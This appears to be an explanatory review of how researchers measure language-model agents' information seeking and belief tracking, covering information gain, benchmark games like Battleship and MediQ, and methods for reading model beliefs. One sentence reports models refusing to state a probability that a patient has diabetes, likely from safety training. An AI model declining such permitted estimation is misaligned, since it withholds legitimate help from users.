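# Measuring how well language-model agents seek information and update beliefs, and whether the measures track real ability

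## What does it mean for an agent to seek information and track beliefs?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as sending a message, running a search or calling a tool. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Often the agent starts without information it needs. For example, a patient might report a cough without mentioning the blood-pressure pills that cause it, or a customer might say that their phone has no signal without mentioning that the trouble began abroad. To do the job well, the agent has to notice that information is missing, ask for it, and update its view of the case based on the reply.

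Language models do not seek missing information by default. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3 medical questions with most of the patient's record missing. Unless the prompt explicitly offered the option to ask a follow-up question, the models always answered without asking one. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) still found much room for improvement in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of its puzzles, several of which withhold information that the model has to draw out over many turns.

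Tests of how agents seek information and track beliefs share a simple layout. The agent can ask questions about a hidden fact, and an answerer replies. The answerer may be a short program, a second language model or a person, and papers also call it an "oracle", "user simulator" or "Spotter". At the end, the agent commits to a decision, such as a diagnosis or a guess, which the tester can score.

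### The loop of question and answer

Suppose the hidden fact is which of eight animals the answerer has in mind. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden facts. Before the first question, it has no reason to favour any animal, so it assigns each a probability of one eighth. It asks whether the animal can swim, and the answerer says yes. The agent rules out the animals that cannot swim, spreads the probability over the rest, and chooses its next question based on the animals that remain.

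The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It models an agent that makes a series of choices towards a goal without seeing the true state of the world ("partially observable"), where the current state and choice determine the probabilities of the next state ("Markov"). *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version in which the hidden state stays fixed for the whole conversation, so a question changes only the information the agent has. This simplification suits most of these tests.

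For an ideal reasoner, Bayes' rule fixes the revised belief exactly. Take each possible fact, multiply its old probability by the chance that it would have produced the answer just received, and rescale so that everything sums to one:

new belief in s = (old belief in s × chance of this answer if s is true) ÷ (overall chance of this answer)

When the answerer never errs, the middle term is always 1 or 0, and the rule just rules out every possibility the answer contradicts. The resulting belief is the Bayesian reference, which is a good standard of comparison when the task is small enough to compute it. For instance, the evaluator in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) keeps an exact posterior (the belief after the evidence) for each conversation and uses it as the reference.

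A language model does no such calculation on a visible list of probabilities. Zou and colleagues (2025) write that the model's belief is only implicit, somewhere in its written reasoning or internal activations, and that nobody can recover it precisely. Any description of what a model "believes" is inferred from its outputs.

A later paper, *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), splits the loop into action selection and belief tracking. Action selection takes the current belief and produces the next question, which determines what the agent can learn. Belief tracking takes the old belief, the question and the answer, and produces a new belief that has to reflect the earlier answers as well as the latest one. The probability of a whole conversation is then the product of the probabilities of the agent's questions,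 the answerer's replies and the agent's updates. The agent controls only its questions and updates, so a vague or mistaken answerer can make a sound agent look bad.

Seeking information and tracking beliefs depend on each other. An agent that has lost track of an answer may well ask the same question again, so a fault in belief tracking can show up as a wasted question. If an agent asks only uninformative questions, it learns nothing it can use to update its beliefs, however good it is at tracking them.

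Two abilities fit this division less neatly. The first is knowing when to stop seeking information. Giving the final answer is formally an action, so stopping falls under action selection, but it depends on judging correctly how much is still uncertain. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) treats asking informative questions and recognising that enough is known as two distinct skills, and rewards them separately in training. The second is acting on beliefs. An agent can hold the right information and still act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies an agent in a small grid world described in text, counts such cases separately from errors about the state of the world. The two-part division is still the most useful one for what follows, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

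### Measuring uncertainty in bits

To say that one question is better than another, researchers need a unit. They borrow it from information theory. The entropy of a belief is the amount of uncertainty in it:

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over the possible facts s and p(s) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. If N candidates are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so eight candidates make 3 bits, four make 2, and a single remaining candidate makes 0.

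Realized information gain is the entropy of the agent's belief before a question minus the entropy after the answer. It can't be known in advance because it depends on which answer comes. Expected information gain (EIG) can be calculated beforehand by averaging the gain over all possible answers, weighted by their probability under the current belief. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines both quantities for experiments in general, which include asking a question as a special case. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces EIG to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed choosing experiments by the information they should yield, and adds that his original rationale did not come from decision theory. EIG measures the expected amount of information in bits, regardless of how useful that information is.

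We can see how the two quantities differ by comparing a question that splits the eight animals four and four with one that singles out the penguin.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Gain after "yes" | Gain after "no" | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it one of these four? | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is it the penguin? | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.54 bits |

The first question leaves four candidates whatever the reply, so the entropy drops from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. A "yes" to the second question identifies the animal and gains all 3 bits. But seven times in eight the reply is "no", which leaves seven candidates and log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits of entropy, a gain of only 0.19. The expected gain is therefore 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits. An agent that asks about the penguin and happens to be right has a higher realized gain than one that halves the candidates, even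 though its question had a lower expected gain. Over many games the luck evens out. Halving always finds the animal in three questions, while naming animals one at a time takes about 4.4 on average and sometimes seven.

For yes-or-no questions with reliable answers there is a shortcut: the EIG equals the entropy of the answer itself. A question whose answer the agent can already predict is worth nothing, and Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, note that the value peaks when "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. (An answerer that makes mistakes lowers these figures.)

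EIG depends on whose belief is used to calculate it. Suppose an agent asks the halving question, gets an answer, and asks the same question again. The repeated question has an EIG of zero under the Bayesian reference, which retains the first answer. If the agent has forgotten that answer, the repeated question has an EIG of one bit under the agent's own belief.

Realized gain can be negative. Suppose an agent puts 90% on the penguin and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven animals, which gives an entropy of 0.75 bits. It asks whether the animal is the penguin, is told "no", and now has seven equally likely candidates and 2.81 bits of uncertainty. By this measure it has lost about 2 bits, even though it has just corrected a serious error. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, not whether it is right, so an agent that grows steadily surer of the wrong animal will show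 repeated gains. The EIG of a question, by contrast, is never negative if the belief that supplies the probabilities is also updated by Bayes' rule.

### Four tasks that recur

Much of the evidence on these abilities comes from a handful of games and simulations, in slightly different versions.

In 20 Questions, one player thinks of something and the other asks up to twenty yes-or-no questions to find out what it is. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the target from a finite set of candidates, lets the model write its own questions, and allows the answerer to say "pass" when a question is ambiguous. The difficulty varies a good deal between versions. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) gives the questioner the list of candidates at the start, and *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) uses only animals and stops after ten rounds.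 The "Twenty Questions" puzzle in the set by Badola and colleagues is a different test, in which the model picks the secret word and has to answer consistently.

Collaborative Battleship, by Grand and colleagues, hides four ships, each two to five tiles long, on an 8×8 board. A Captain sees only the tiles uncovered so far. On each turn, the Captain can ask a question or fire at a tile, with a limit of 15 questions and 40 shots per game. A Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only "yes" or "no", so the Captain can't simply ask for the coordinates of every ship.

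Preference estimation goes back to a film-recommendation puzzle by Badola and colleagues, in which the model probes a simulated user for ten turns and then picks a film for that user from a new set. Zou and colleagues (2026) adapted the puzzle to test the model's estimate of the user's preferences. Every film has known scores on several attributes, the user has a hidden weight between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and the agent starts by guessing 0.5 for every weight. It then names two films (in one version, also a few attributes the user should consider), is told whether the user prefers the first, and revises its guess. The reward depends on how much closer the final guess is to the true weights than the first guess was.

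In MediQ, the agent plays a doctor. In the original version by Li and colleagues, the agent starts with a multiple-choice medical question and the patient's age, gender and chief complaint, while a simulated patient has the full record. On each turn, the agent may ask the patient a question or answer the medical question. The 2026 version by Zou and colleagues allows eight turns and makes the agent state its beliefs by rating its support for each of the four options from 0 to 1 after every reply.

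### Why the final score does not show which half failed

An ability, a proxy for it and a task outcome are easy to confuse. The ability is what the tester wants to measure, such as skill at choosing questions, but nobody can observe it directly. The tester instead computes a proxy, such as the average EIG of the questions. The task outcome is the result that ultimately matters, such as a correct diagnosis or sunk ships. Outcomes often serve as proxies too. Li and colleagues, for example, write that the quality of a medical question is not trivial to measure, so they judge their agents by the accuracy of the final answer and the number of questions asked.

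That is a reasonable start, but it can't show where an agent goes wrong. Suppose two agents play the eight-animal game, each with three questions before a final guess. The first asks three perfect halving questions, which are enough to identify the animal, but forgets one of the answers. Two animals fit the answers it remembers, so it guesses right half the time. The second remembers every answer but asks about the penguin, then the shark, then the owl. It hits the animal in three games out of eight. In the other five it has five candidates left and guesses right one time in five, so its overall success rate is 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/5, which is also one half. The first agent obtained all 3 bits of information and needs a better memory, while the second obtained about 1.55 bits on average and needs to ask better questions. Training aimed at one fault would not fix the other.

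In real tasks, agents can reach the same score in other ways too. An agent may not need the answers to its questions. Huang and colleagues report that a model with 30 billion parameters gets roughly 60 to 70% of MediQ cases right from the opening information alone. An agent may also learn everything it needs and then fail at the rest of the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) requires the agent to question an operator and then submit a plan, and we can't tell from a bad first plan alone whether the agent failed to ask or failed to model and solve the problem.

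Huang and colleagues therefore score whether the information an agent acquired determines the correct answer, regardless of the answer the agent gives. They call this final sufficiency. By this measure, the forgetful agent that asks good questions succeeds in every game, while the careful agent that asks poor questions succeeds in three out of eight.

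## How is the informativeness of a question measured?

Final sufficiency is measured over a whole conversation, so it can't show which questions helped or how close a failed conversation came to succeeding. Scoring individual questions requires a finer measure, and which one a tester can use depends on how much of the task they can specify in advance. If they can list every possible answer, they can calculate each question's information gain in bits. Otherwise, they have to estimate the gain or count something that usually correlates with it.

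### Crossing candidates off a list

The easiest case is a closed list. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, hid one of the world's 40 most populous cities. One language model asked yes-or-no questions, a second answered them, and a third, the "Pruner", crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out. If the questioner asked whether the city was in Asia and the answer was "no", the Pruner removed every Asian city. The score of a question is the fall in entropy, with all the remaining cities equally likely:

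gain = log₂(cities before) − log₂(cities after)

This is a realized gain, so a lucky first guess scores the full log₂ 40, or 5.32, bits. The gains in a game also add up to the total fall in entropy, so every game that narrows the list to one city scores 5.32 bits, whether it took six questions or twenty-six. Five of the model set-ups in the study found the city every time, so on this measure they have the same total and differ only in their gain per turn. When the models could see the remaining list, Qwen3-30B with written reasoning averaged 0.78 bits per turn over about 7 turns, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.64 bits over about 9.

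A low score can mean that the agent chose badly or that it had nothing better to ask. Pedrozo and colleagues extracted the questions that the reasoning models had considered in their written reasoning and calculated how much a model would have gained by asking each one. Testers can then compare the chosen question with the alternatives the model had considered, which helps tell the two cases apart.

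The method assumes that the list is complete, that the cities are equally likely and that the Pruner makes no mistakes. The Pruner here was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. If it crosses off too many cities, the question's score is too high, even when the hidden city is one of those crossed off. The score is also based on the Pruner's list, which may be quite different from what the questioner has worked out. When Qwen3-8B played without written reasoning and without seeing the list, its questions removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average, leaving little more than one city on the list, but it found the hidden city in only 8% of games.

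### Allowing for wrong answers

Counting breaks down when the answerer can be wrong, because an answer then makes some candidates less likely without ruling them out. For Battleship, Grand and colleagues use a formula for EIG that allows for this:

EIG = H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

Here p is the probability, under the current belief, that the true answer is "yes", e is the probability that the answerer gives the opposite of the true answer, and H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The agent hears "yes" if the true answer is "yes" and the answerer gets it right, or if the true answer is "no" and the answerer gets it wrong. The probability of hearing "yes" is therefore (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which simplifies to e + (1 − 2e)p. So the first term is the agent's uncertainty about what it will hear. The second term subtracts the part of that uncertainty that is only about whether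 the answerer will make a mistake, which has nothing to do with the hidden ships.

With p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47, so the EIG is about 0.53 bits. This is the most any yes-or-no question can yield with this answerer, and almost half a bit less than the same question would yield without errors. The same error rate reduces the EIG of the penguin question from the eight-animal game from 0.54 bits to 0.25. At e = 0.5 the answers are random, so every question has an EIG of zero.

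Grand and colleagues used an error rate of e = 0.1 for every question, based on how accurately GPT-5 answered questions from human games. But GPT-5 got 98% right when the board alone was enough to answer, and 88% when the question was vague or ambiguous or depended on earlier turns. With those two error rates, the formula gives an evenly balanced question 0.86 bits in the first case and 0.48 in the second. Using a single rate therefore overvalues the second kind of question relative to the first. Grand and colleagues suggest inferring the rate for each answerer, which would help with careless answerers but wouldn't account for differences between questions.

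The formula also implies that asking the same question twice can be useful. After a balanced question and a "yes", the agent is 90% sure of the answer, and repeating the question would add another 0.21 bits. This assumes that the answerer's errors are independent. An answerer that misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, in which case the repeat adds no information.

### Turning questions into programs

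To use the formula, a tester needs p. In Battleship, finding p requires answering a freely worded question for every board that could still be the true one, and there are about a billion valid boards. Grand and colleagues get around this problem in two steps.

The method keeps a weighted sample of boards that fit the tiles uncovered so far. A language model translates the question into a short Python program that takes a board and returns true or false. Running the program on every sampled board gives p, the share of the weight on boards that return true. If p = 0.6, for example, the EIG is about 0.51 bits. After the answer comes, the method multiplies each board's weight by 1 − e if the board agrees with the answer and by e if it disagrees, then rescales the weights. The method's main strength is that nobody has to list the possible questions in advance.

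The method is good at finding wasted questions, because a question's expected information gain (EIG) is zero if its answer is the same on every sampled board. Zero-EIG questions made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, while people and GPT-5 rarely asked them.

The weak point of this method is the translation of questions into programs. Grand and colleagues print several programs that a model wrote for questions from human games. One player asked about undiscovered ships "in Row e", but the program checks column 5, even though rows have letters and columns have numbers in this game. Another player asked whether a ship was in row C or row E, and the program ignores the rows and checks only whether any horizontal ship is still unfound. A third program, for "Is red close to green?", counts the ships as close only if they share an edge, which is one reasonable reading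 among several. These programs were used to answer questions, but the EIG calculation depends on the same kind of translation. Grand and colleagues include translation errors in e, as if they flipped answers at random, but a program that checks the wrong line gives an exact figure for a different question.

The calculation also depends on the sampled boards, so it needs a way to generate plausible hidden states. Grand and colleagues could write a generator by hand for Battleship, but they acknowledge that other settings may require a learned one. It is hard to see what would correspond to a random valid board for a patient or a customer complaint.

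### Dividing by the uncertainty that remains

Raw EIG can be hard to compare across turns, since an agent with one bit of uncertainty left can't gain two. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the EIG of a question by the entropy of the belief at that point:

normalized EIG = EIG ÷ remaining entropy

The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question should remove. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

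Although this normalization solves one problem of comparison, it gives equally good questions different scores depending on how much entropy remains. An agent that plays the eight-animal game perfectly asks three questions, each with an EIG of 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can have. The entropy before each question is 3 bits, then 2, then 1, so the normalized scores are 0.33, 0.5 and 1. An agent's average therefore depends on how far its games progress and how many candidates there were at the start. With 405 equally likely candidates, the best possible yes-or-no opening question scores only about 0.12.

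We can also divide a question's EIG by the highest EIG available, as Grand and colleagues do when they compare their agents' EIG with the ceiling of 0.53 bits. All three of the perfect player's questions would then score 1. This ratio shows how close a question comes to the maximum, whereas dividing by the remaining entropy shows what share of the remaining uncertainty the question is expected to remove.

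Both versions still score one question at a time, which can be very misleading when facts matter only in combination. Suppose an agent has to find out whether two switches are in the same position, and each is equally likely to be up or down. Learning the position of one switch leaves the chance of a match at one half. So if we calculate EIG over whether the switches match, the agent's first question gets zero and its second gets 1 bit, even though the agent needs both answers. If we instead calculate EIG over the positions of both switches, each question gets 1 bit, but so does a question about an irrelevant third switch once we include its position in the belief.

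### Scoring against a known set of missing facts

For problems like the two switches, the measure has to treat the missing facts as a set, which is possible if the tester builds the problem and knows exactly what is missing.

QuestBench, by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025), is an early benchmark of this kind. As Huang and colleagues describe it, each problem is a constraint satisfaction problem, with variables, the values they can take, rules that link them, some known values and a target. The tester removes one value that the agent needs, and the agent's question is right only if it asks for that variable.

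Huang and colleagues extended the idea to problems in which up to four values are missing. Their test suite, MT-INFOSEEK, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They call a set of variables sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values turn out to be. A minimal sufficient set has as few variables as possible, and its size, k, measures how much is missing. For the two switches, k is 2 and the set contains both positions, so a question about either one counts as correct.

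Their own example is a guessing game in which the agent already knows that the animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. It can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. (Some sharks lay eggs, and this table assumes that the shark does.)

| | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes | no |
| Dolphin | no | no | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
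| Turtle | no | yes | no |

No two of these facts can tell all four animals apart, so the minimal sufficient set has all three and k = 3. But a particular game may need fewer. If the animal is the shark, the question about gills is enough to identify it. Only the turtle needs all three questions. Huang and colleagues say that the penguin does, to exclude the fish, the mammal and the reptile, but this seems to be a slip, because only the penguin has feathers and so a "yes" to that question is enough by their own definition. Their general point still holds that k describes the worst case and the number of facts an agent needs depends on the hidden answer.

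Final sufficiency works the same way. After the conversation, a program checks whether every possibility that fits the known values and the answers has the same target. If so, the agent gathered enough information. An agent that asks only about gills passes this test in the shark's game and fails it in the other three. Huang and colleagues reduce the effect of such luck by running each problem with every possible hidden answer. In the logic, mathematics and gene-regulation tasks, they also use an unhelpful answerer, which picks the truthful reply that keeps the most possibilities open.

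Because the set is known, Huang and colleagues can also score individual questions. They calculate the share of the agent's questions that ask about a member of the set, the fraction of the set it has covered, the turn on which it first has sufficient information, and how often it keeps asking after that. In their medical tasks, where one finding determines which test makes sense next, they compare the order of the agent's questions with the order in a clinical guideline.

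Huang and colleagues tested whether models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash can identify what is missing before they ask anything. In the logic problems, no model named the exact set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. The models usually detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. With two facts missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

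A problem may have several minimal sufficient sets, and an agent that asks about one of them would score badly if the tester used another. In the logic problems, Huang and colleagues avoid this by forbidding questions about the alternatives, which makes the scoring fair but the task less natural. A fact outside every minimal set can also sometimes settle a particular game. An agent that asks about it gets credit under final sufficiency, but the question counts as a miss in the share of correct questions.

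Final sufficiency also gives no partial credit, so an agent that obtains two of three necessary facts scores the same as one that obtains none. An agent gets full marks if it asks about everything it can, so the score is meaningful only when reported with the number of questions asked or when that number is limited.

The larger assumption is that somebody knows all the rules and that a sufficient set exists. Huang and colleagues also assign every question the same cost, though they note that real questions differ in cost and that some gaps can't be closed with any available evidence. Even within MT-INFOSEEK, they report final sufficiency only for logic, mathematics and gene regulation, not for the medical tasks or for 20 Questions, where the model can ask anything.

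### Estimating the gain of open-ended questions

Most conversations have neither a list of candidates nor a known set of missing facts. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) studied a game without either, in which a language model has up to 50 turns to identify an everyday object. The model can ask questions such as "What material is it made of?" They ran the game with 858 objects and estimated the information gain of each question with two methods, one based on a language model's judgment and one on a public database.

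The model-based method replaces the candidates with concepts. After each answer, a separate language model, the "Interpreter", lists the concepts that the answer bears on and gives each a score r between −1 and 1. For "It's shiny and metallic", it might return 0.9 for metal, 0.7 for steel and 0.6 for aluminium. A negative score becomes a positive score for the opposite, so −0.8 for plastic turns into 0.8 for "not plastic". The belief is a set of weights on these concepts, and it starts out empty. The method multiplies the weight of a concept already in the belief by eʳ, adds each new concept with a weight of eʳ, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

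gain = Σ new weight × log(new weight ÷ old weight)

A concept that was not in the belief before counts as having had a weight of 10⁻¹².

Hutson and colleagues write that this value increases as the belief becomes more focused. But it measures change, and a belief can change a great deal without becoming more focused. For example, a belief that gives "man-made" and "handheld" weights of one half each has 1 bit of entropy. If an answer supports "handheld" with a score of 0.9, the weight of "handheld" rises to 0.71 and the gain is 0.13 bits. If the answer instead introduces "metal" with the same score, "metal" takes a weight of 0.71 and the two old concepts keep about 0.14 each. The gain is then about 27 bits, because the formula divides 0.71 by 10⁻¹². Yet the belief has become less focused, with its entropy rising to 1.16 bits.

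By the formula as printed, the score depends mostly on how much weight goes to concepts that nobody has mentioned yet. That may be a sensible way to judge a question, and higher scores did go with shorter games. But the score doesn't measure a fall in uncertainty, so we can't compare it with the measurements in bits from the earlier sections. The formula also makes concepts compete for a fixed total of probability, which is odd because an object can be metal, handheld and man-made at the same time. Finally, the whole score depends on the Interpreter's judgments, and Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes directly affect the score.

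The other method uses ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge with entries such as "a knife is used for cutting". It starts with every object in the database. A program converts the answer into a numerical vector that represents its meaning and finds the concepts whose vectors have a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.60. It then keeps each object that the database links to at least one of those concepts. The gain is log₂(number of objects before / number after), as in the game with cities.

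This method gives an actual count of candidates and needs no model to judge the answers. But the count depends on the database, which has gaps, especially for unusual objects. If the database has no entry linking the hidden object to the right concept, the method removes that object and counts the removal toward the question's score. The method also keeps every object linked to at least one of the concepts an answer matches, so a more detailed answer that matches two concepts can remove fewer objects and score lower.

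In games played by Llama-3.3 70B, both methods rated questions about attributes, such as size or material, as the most informative. But the model-based method scored location questions below average and direct guesses above average, while the ConceptNet method did the reverse. At least one of the methods must be measuring something other than informativeness, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

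### Borrowing a list of candidates

Huang and colleagues measure open-ended questions differently in their version of 20 Questions. The agent plays without a list of candidates. Afterwards, the tester replays the conversation against a stand-in list, called a surrogate candidate pool, and calculates expected information gain (EIG) as if the agent had been choosing from it.

The replay starts with equal probabilities. For each question the agent asked, a language model labels every candidate in the pool "yes", "no" or, if the case is unclear, "pass". Candidates whose label matches the answer the agent received keep 0.98 of their weight, those labeled "pass" keep 0.50, and the rest keep 0.02. The rescaled weights are the belief for the next question. Because every candidate keeps some weight, one wrong label doesn't eliminate a candidate for good. Huang and colleagues calculate normalized EIG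 from the belief and the labels, and one annotator's choices between pairs of questions mostly agreed with the result.

A question's score depends on which candidates are in the pool. "Is it alive?" may split a mixed pool of animals, places and foods fairly well, but it doesn't narrow a pool of animals. The pool can also omit the hidden target. For general objects, the tests use 200 targets and a pool of 188 candidates, so at least twelve targets are missing unless some repeat. When the target is missing, the replayed belief can only become confident in a wrong candidate, and that belief determines the scores of later questions.

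The labels are another source of error. When Huang and colleagues asked three models whether a T. rex is a living thing, two answered "no" and one answered "yes". When asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, one answered "yes" and two answered "pass". Overall, two other models agreed with the main one on 93% and 94% of answers. That is high, but each question needs a label for every candidate in the pool. If models disagreed at the same rate across the larger pool of 405 candidates, switching the labelling model would change the labels of roughly 25 candidates per question.

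Even a borrowed list is hard to obtain for agents that search the web or a collection of documents. SeekBench, a 2025 benchmark for such agents, relies on annotated traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, searched for and found. Experts mark whether the agent's reasoning is based on the evidence it retrieved, whether it rewords a search that returned poor results, and whether it correctly judges that it has enough evidence to answer. A language model can then apply the same scheme to many more traces.

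Annotation can cover what a formula misses, such as a sensible recovery after a failed search. But its labels have no unit, so they can't show that one search was worth twice as much as another. Annotation also assumes that the judge can recognise a useful step. A judge who doesn't know what the documents contain can assess only whether a search looked reasonable, while one who does may be too hard on a reasonable search that found nothing.

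### Cheap indicators

The roughest measures rely on a simple sign that a question was useful, without measuring beliefs. Zou and colleagues (2026) used two of these to track action selection while training agents.

In their theory, the informativeness of an agent's action selection is the average rise in the probability of the true answer from the start of the conversation to the end. This rise is calculated for an imagined agent that chooses questions as the real one does but updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. This removes the real agent's belief tracking from the score, but the measure works only for whole conversations. In the eight-animal game, the halving question raises the probability of the true animal from 1/8 to 1/4. The question about the penguin raises it to 1 with probability 1/8 and to 1/7 otherwise, which also averages 1/4. The scores differ only after more questions.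 Three halving questions bring the average to 1, while asking about the penguin, the shark and the owl brings it to 1/2.

Zou and colleagues write that informativeness is hard to quantify precisely in practice, so their experiments use simpler stand-ins.

In preference estimation, the indicator is 1 if each of the two films beats the other on at least one compared attribute, and 0 otherwise. If one film is better on every attribute, anyone with positive weights will prefer it, so the agent learns nothing from the reply. An indicator of 0 therefore identifies a useless question, unless the user has unusual tastes.

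A score of 1 means much less. To test this, suppose there are two attributes. The user multiplies each film's score on each attribute by the weight they give that attribute, adds the results, and always chooses the film with the higher total. Before the first question, each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Film A | Film B | Chance that the user prefers A | Indicator | EIG |
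|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 50% | 1 | 1 bit |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.51) | 99.4% | 1 | about 0.05 bits |

In the first pair, the user prefers film A exactly when they care more about the first attribute than the second, which has a probability of 1/2. In the second pair, film A scores much higher on the first attribute and slightly lower on the second. The user prefers film B only if they weight the second attribute more than 80 times as heavily as the first. This has a probability of 1/160, so the agent is already almost certain of the answer. The indicator is 1 for both pairs, but the first question is nearly twenty times as informative.

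The indicator also ignores what the agent has already asked. If the agent shows the first pair again, the reply is certain and the EIG is zero, but the indicator is still 1, so an agent could get a perfect score by repeating that pair on every turn. A good second question would compare (0.9, 0.1) with (0.5, 0.9), which tests whether the first weight is more than twice the second. If the user chose film A the first time, the two replies are again equally likely and the EIG is one bit, but the indicator gives this question the same score as the repeat.

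The indicator also becomes less useful as the number of attributes grows. With two attributes and random scores, one film dominates the other in half of all pairs, so the indicator flags many bad questions. With ten attributes, this happens in about one in 500 pairs, so nearly every question scores 1.

For MediQ, Zou and colleagues count the new clinical facts in the patient's reply to each question. If the patient mentions three facts and the agent has already heard one of them, the question scores 2. A repeated question scores 0 because it brings no new facts. The measure requires someone to divide the patient's record into separate facts, and it gives every fact the same weight.

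Counting the facts a question reveals is a poor measure of its informativeness, because some facts reduce uncertainty more than others. Suppose a patient has a cough and four possible diagnoses are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The agent asks about her home life and learns that she lives with her sister, works in an office and has no pets. If none of this bears on the diagnosis, the question scores 3 for the facts it revealed but gains 0 bits. The agent then asks about medication and learns that she started taking a blood-pressure pill known to cause coughs just before hers began. If that settles the diagnosis, the question scores only 1 but gains all 2 bits. The count therefore ranks the first question higher, even though only the second helped with the diagnosis. Even when every fact is relevant, two facts that support the same conclusion may add little more information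 than one.

The count depends on the simulated patient as well as the agent. A broad request such as "Tell me more about yourself" can bring out many facts at once, whereas a precise question has one short answer. A sensible question scores 0 if the patient's record doesn't contain the answer. The same questions all score higher with a talkative patient.

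## How can a language model's belief be read?

Most of the measures above calculate a question's value from a belief that the tester supplied, such as the Pruner's list of cities or a sample of Battleship boards. The agent's own belief may be different, so to find out how the agent interpreted the answers, a tester has to measure that belief. Testers can ask the model for it, compute it from token probabilities, estimate it from repeated guesses, infer it from choices or decode it from the model's internal activations. These methods can give different results for the same model and question.

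### Asking for a number

The simplest way is to ask the model how likely something is and take the number it writes. This requires only sending and receiving text, so it works with any commercial model.

The wording of a prompt can affect the confidence a model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models put into words with internal confidence signals on ten tasks. The two agreed only weakly on individual questions, and attitude cues in the prompt raised the stated confidence without improving the agreement. Models may also refuse to state a probability, as they often did in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* when Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked how likely it was that a patient had diabetes. Safety training probably caused these refusals.

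Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. The probabilities of a complete set of alternatives should sum to one, a broad event should be at least as likely as a narrower one within it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same number. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), newer models still often break them when each question is asked in a separate conversation. Within a single dialogue, violations fell to three of the 30 scenarios for a Gemini model and one for a Gemma model. But in a single dialogue the model's earlier answers are in its context and it can make later ones fit them, so this coherence is weaker evidence of a settled belief than it looks.

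A tester who asks about a list of candidates also influences the belief by choosing the list. An agent that had never considered a penguin may give it some probability once it appears on the list, and an agent that suspects an animal missing from the list cannot report that suspicion. The answers may then need rescaling. For example, the support ratings that Zou and colleagues (2026) collect in MediQ need not sum to one. Dividing ratings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 by their total gives 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. Ratings of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same result, so rescaling removes the difference between strong and weak support.

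### Reading token probabilities

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to read a model's beliefs in 20 Questions. After each answer, they add the words "Is the secret" to the conversation and calculate the probability that the model would continue with the name of the hidden target.

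This method requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to a phrase chosen by the tester. Open-weight models provide this access, but commercial services may not. The tester also has to know the right answer. The method gives the probability of only one candidate answer, so calculating the entropy of the whole belief would mean repeating it for every candidate.

Auzina and colleagues tested the readout on two small Qwen3 models as they read games played by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the probability of the target rose during the games, and it rose more in the games that DeepSeek won. The readout therefore responds to what happens in the game, but it may not respond only to evidence. The questions in a won game probably also contain more words related to the target, which could make the target's name a more likely continuation.

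"Is the secret" also begins a question, and early in a game a good player would continue it with something like "word an animal" instead of a guess. A low probability for "penguin" may therefore mean that the model would not guess yet. If a target has two names, such as "sofa" and "couch", the model splits the probability between them.

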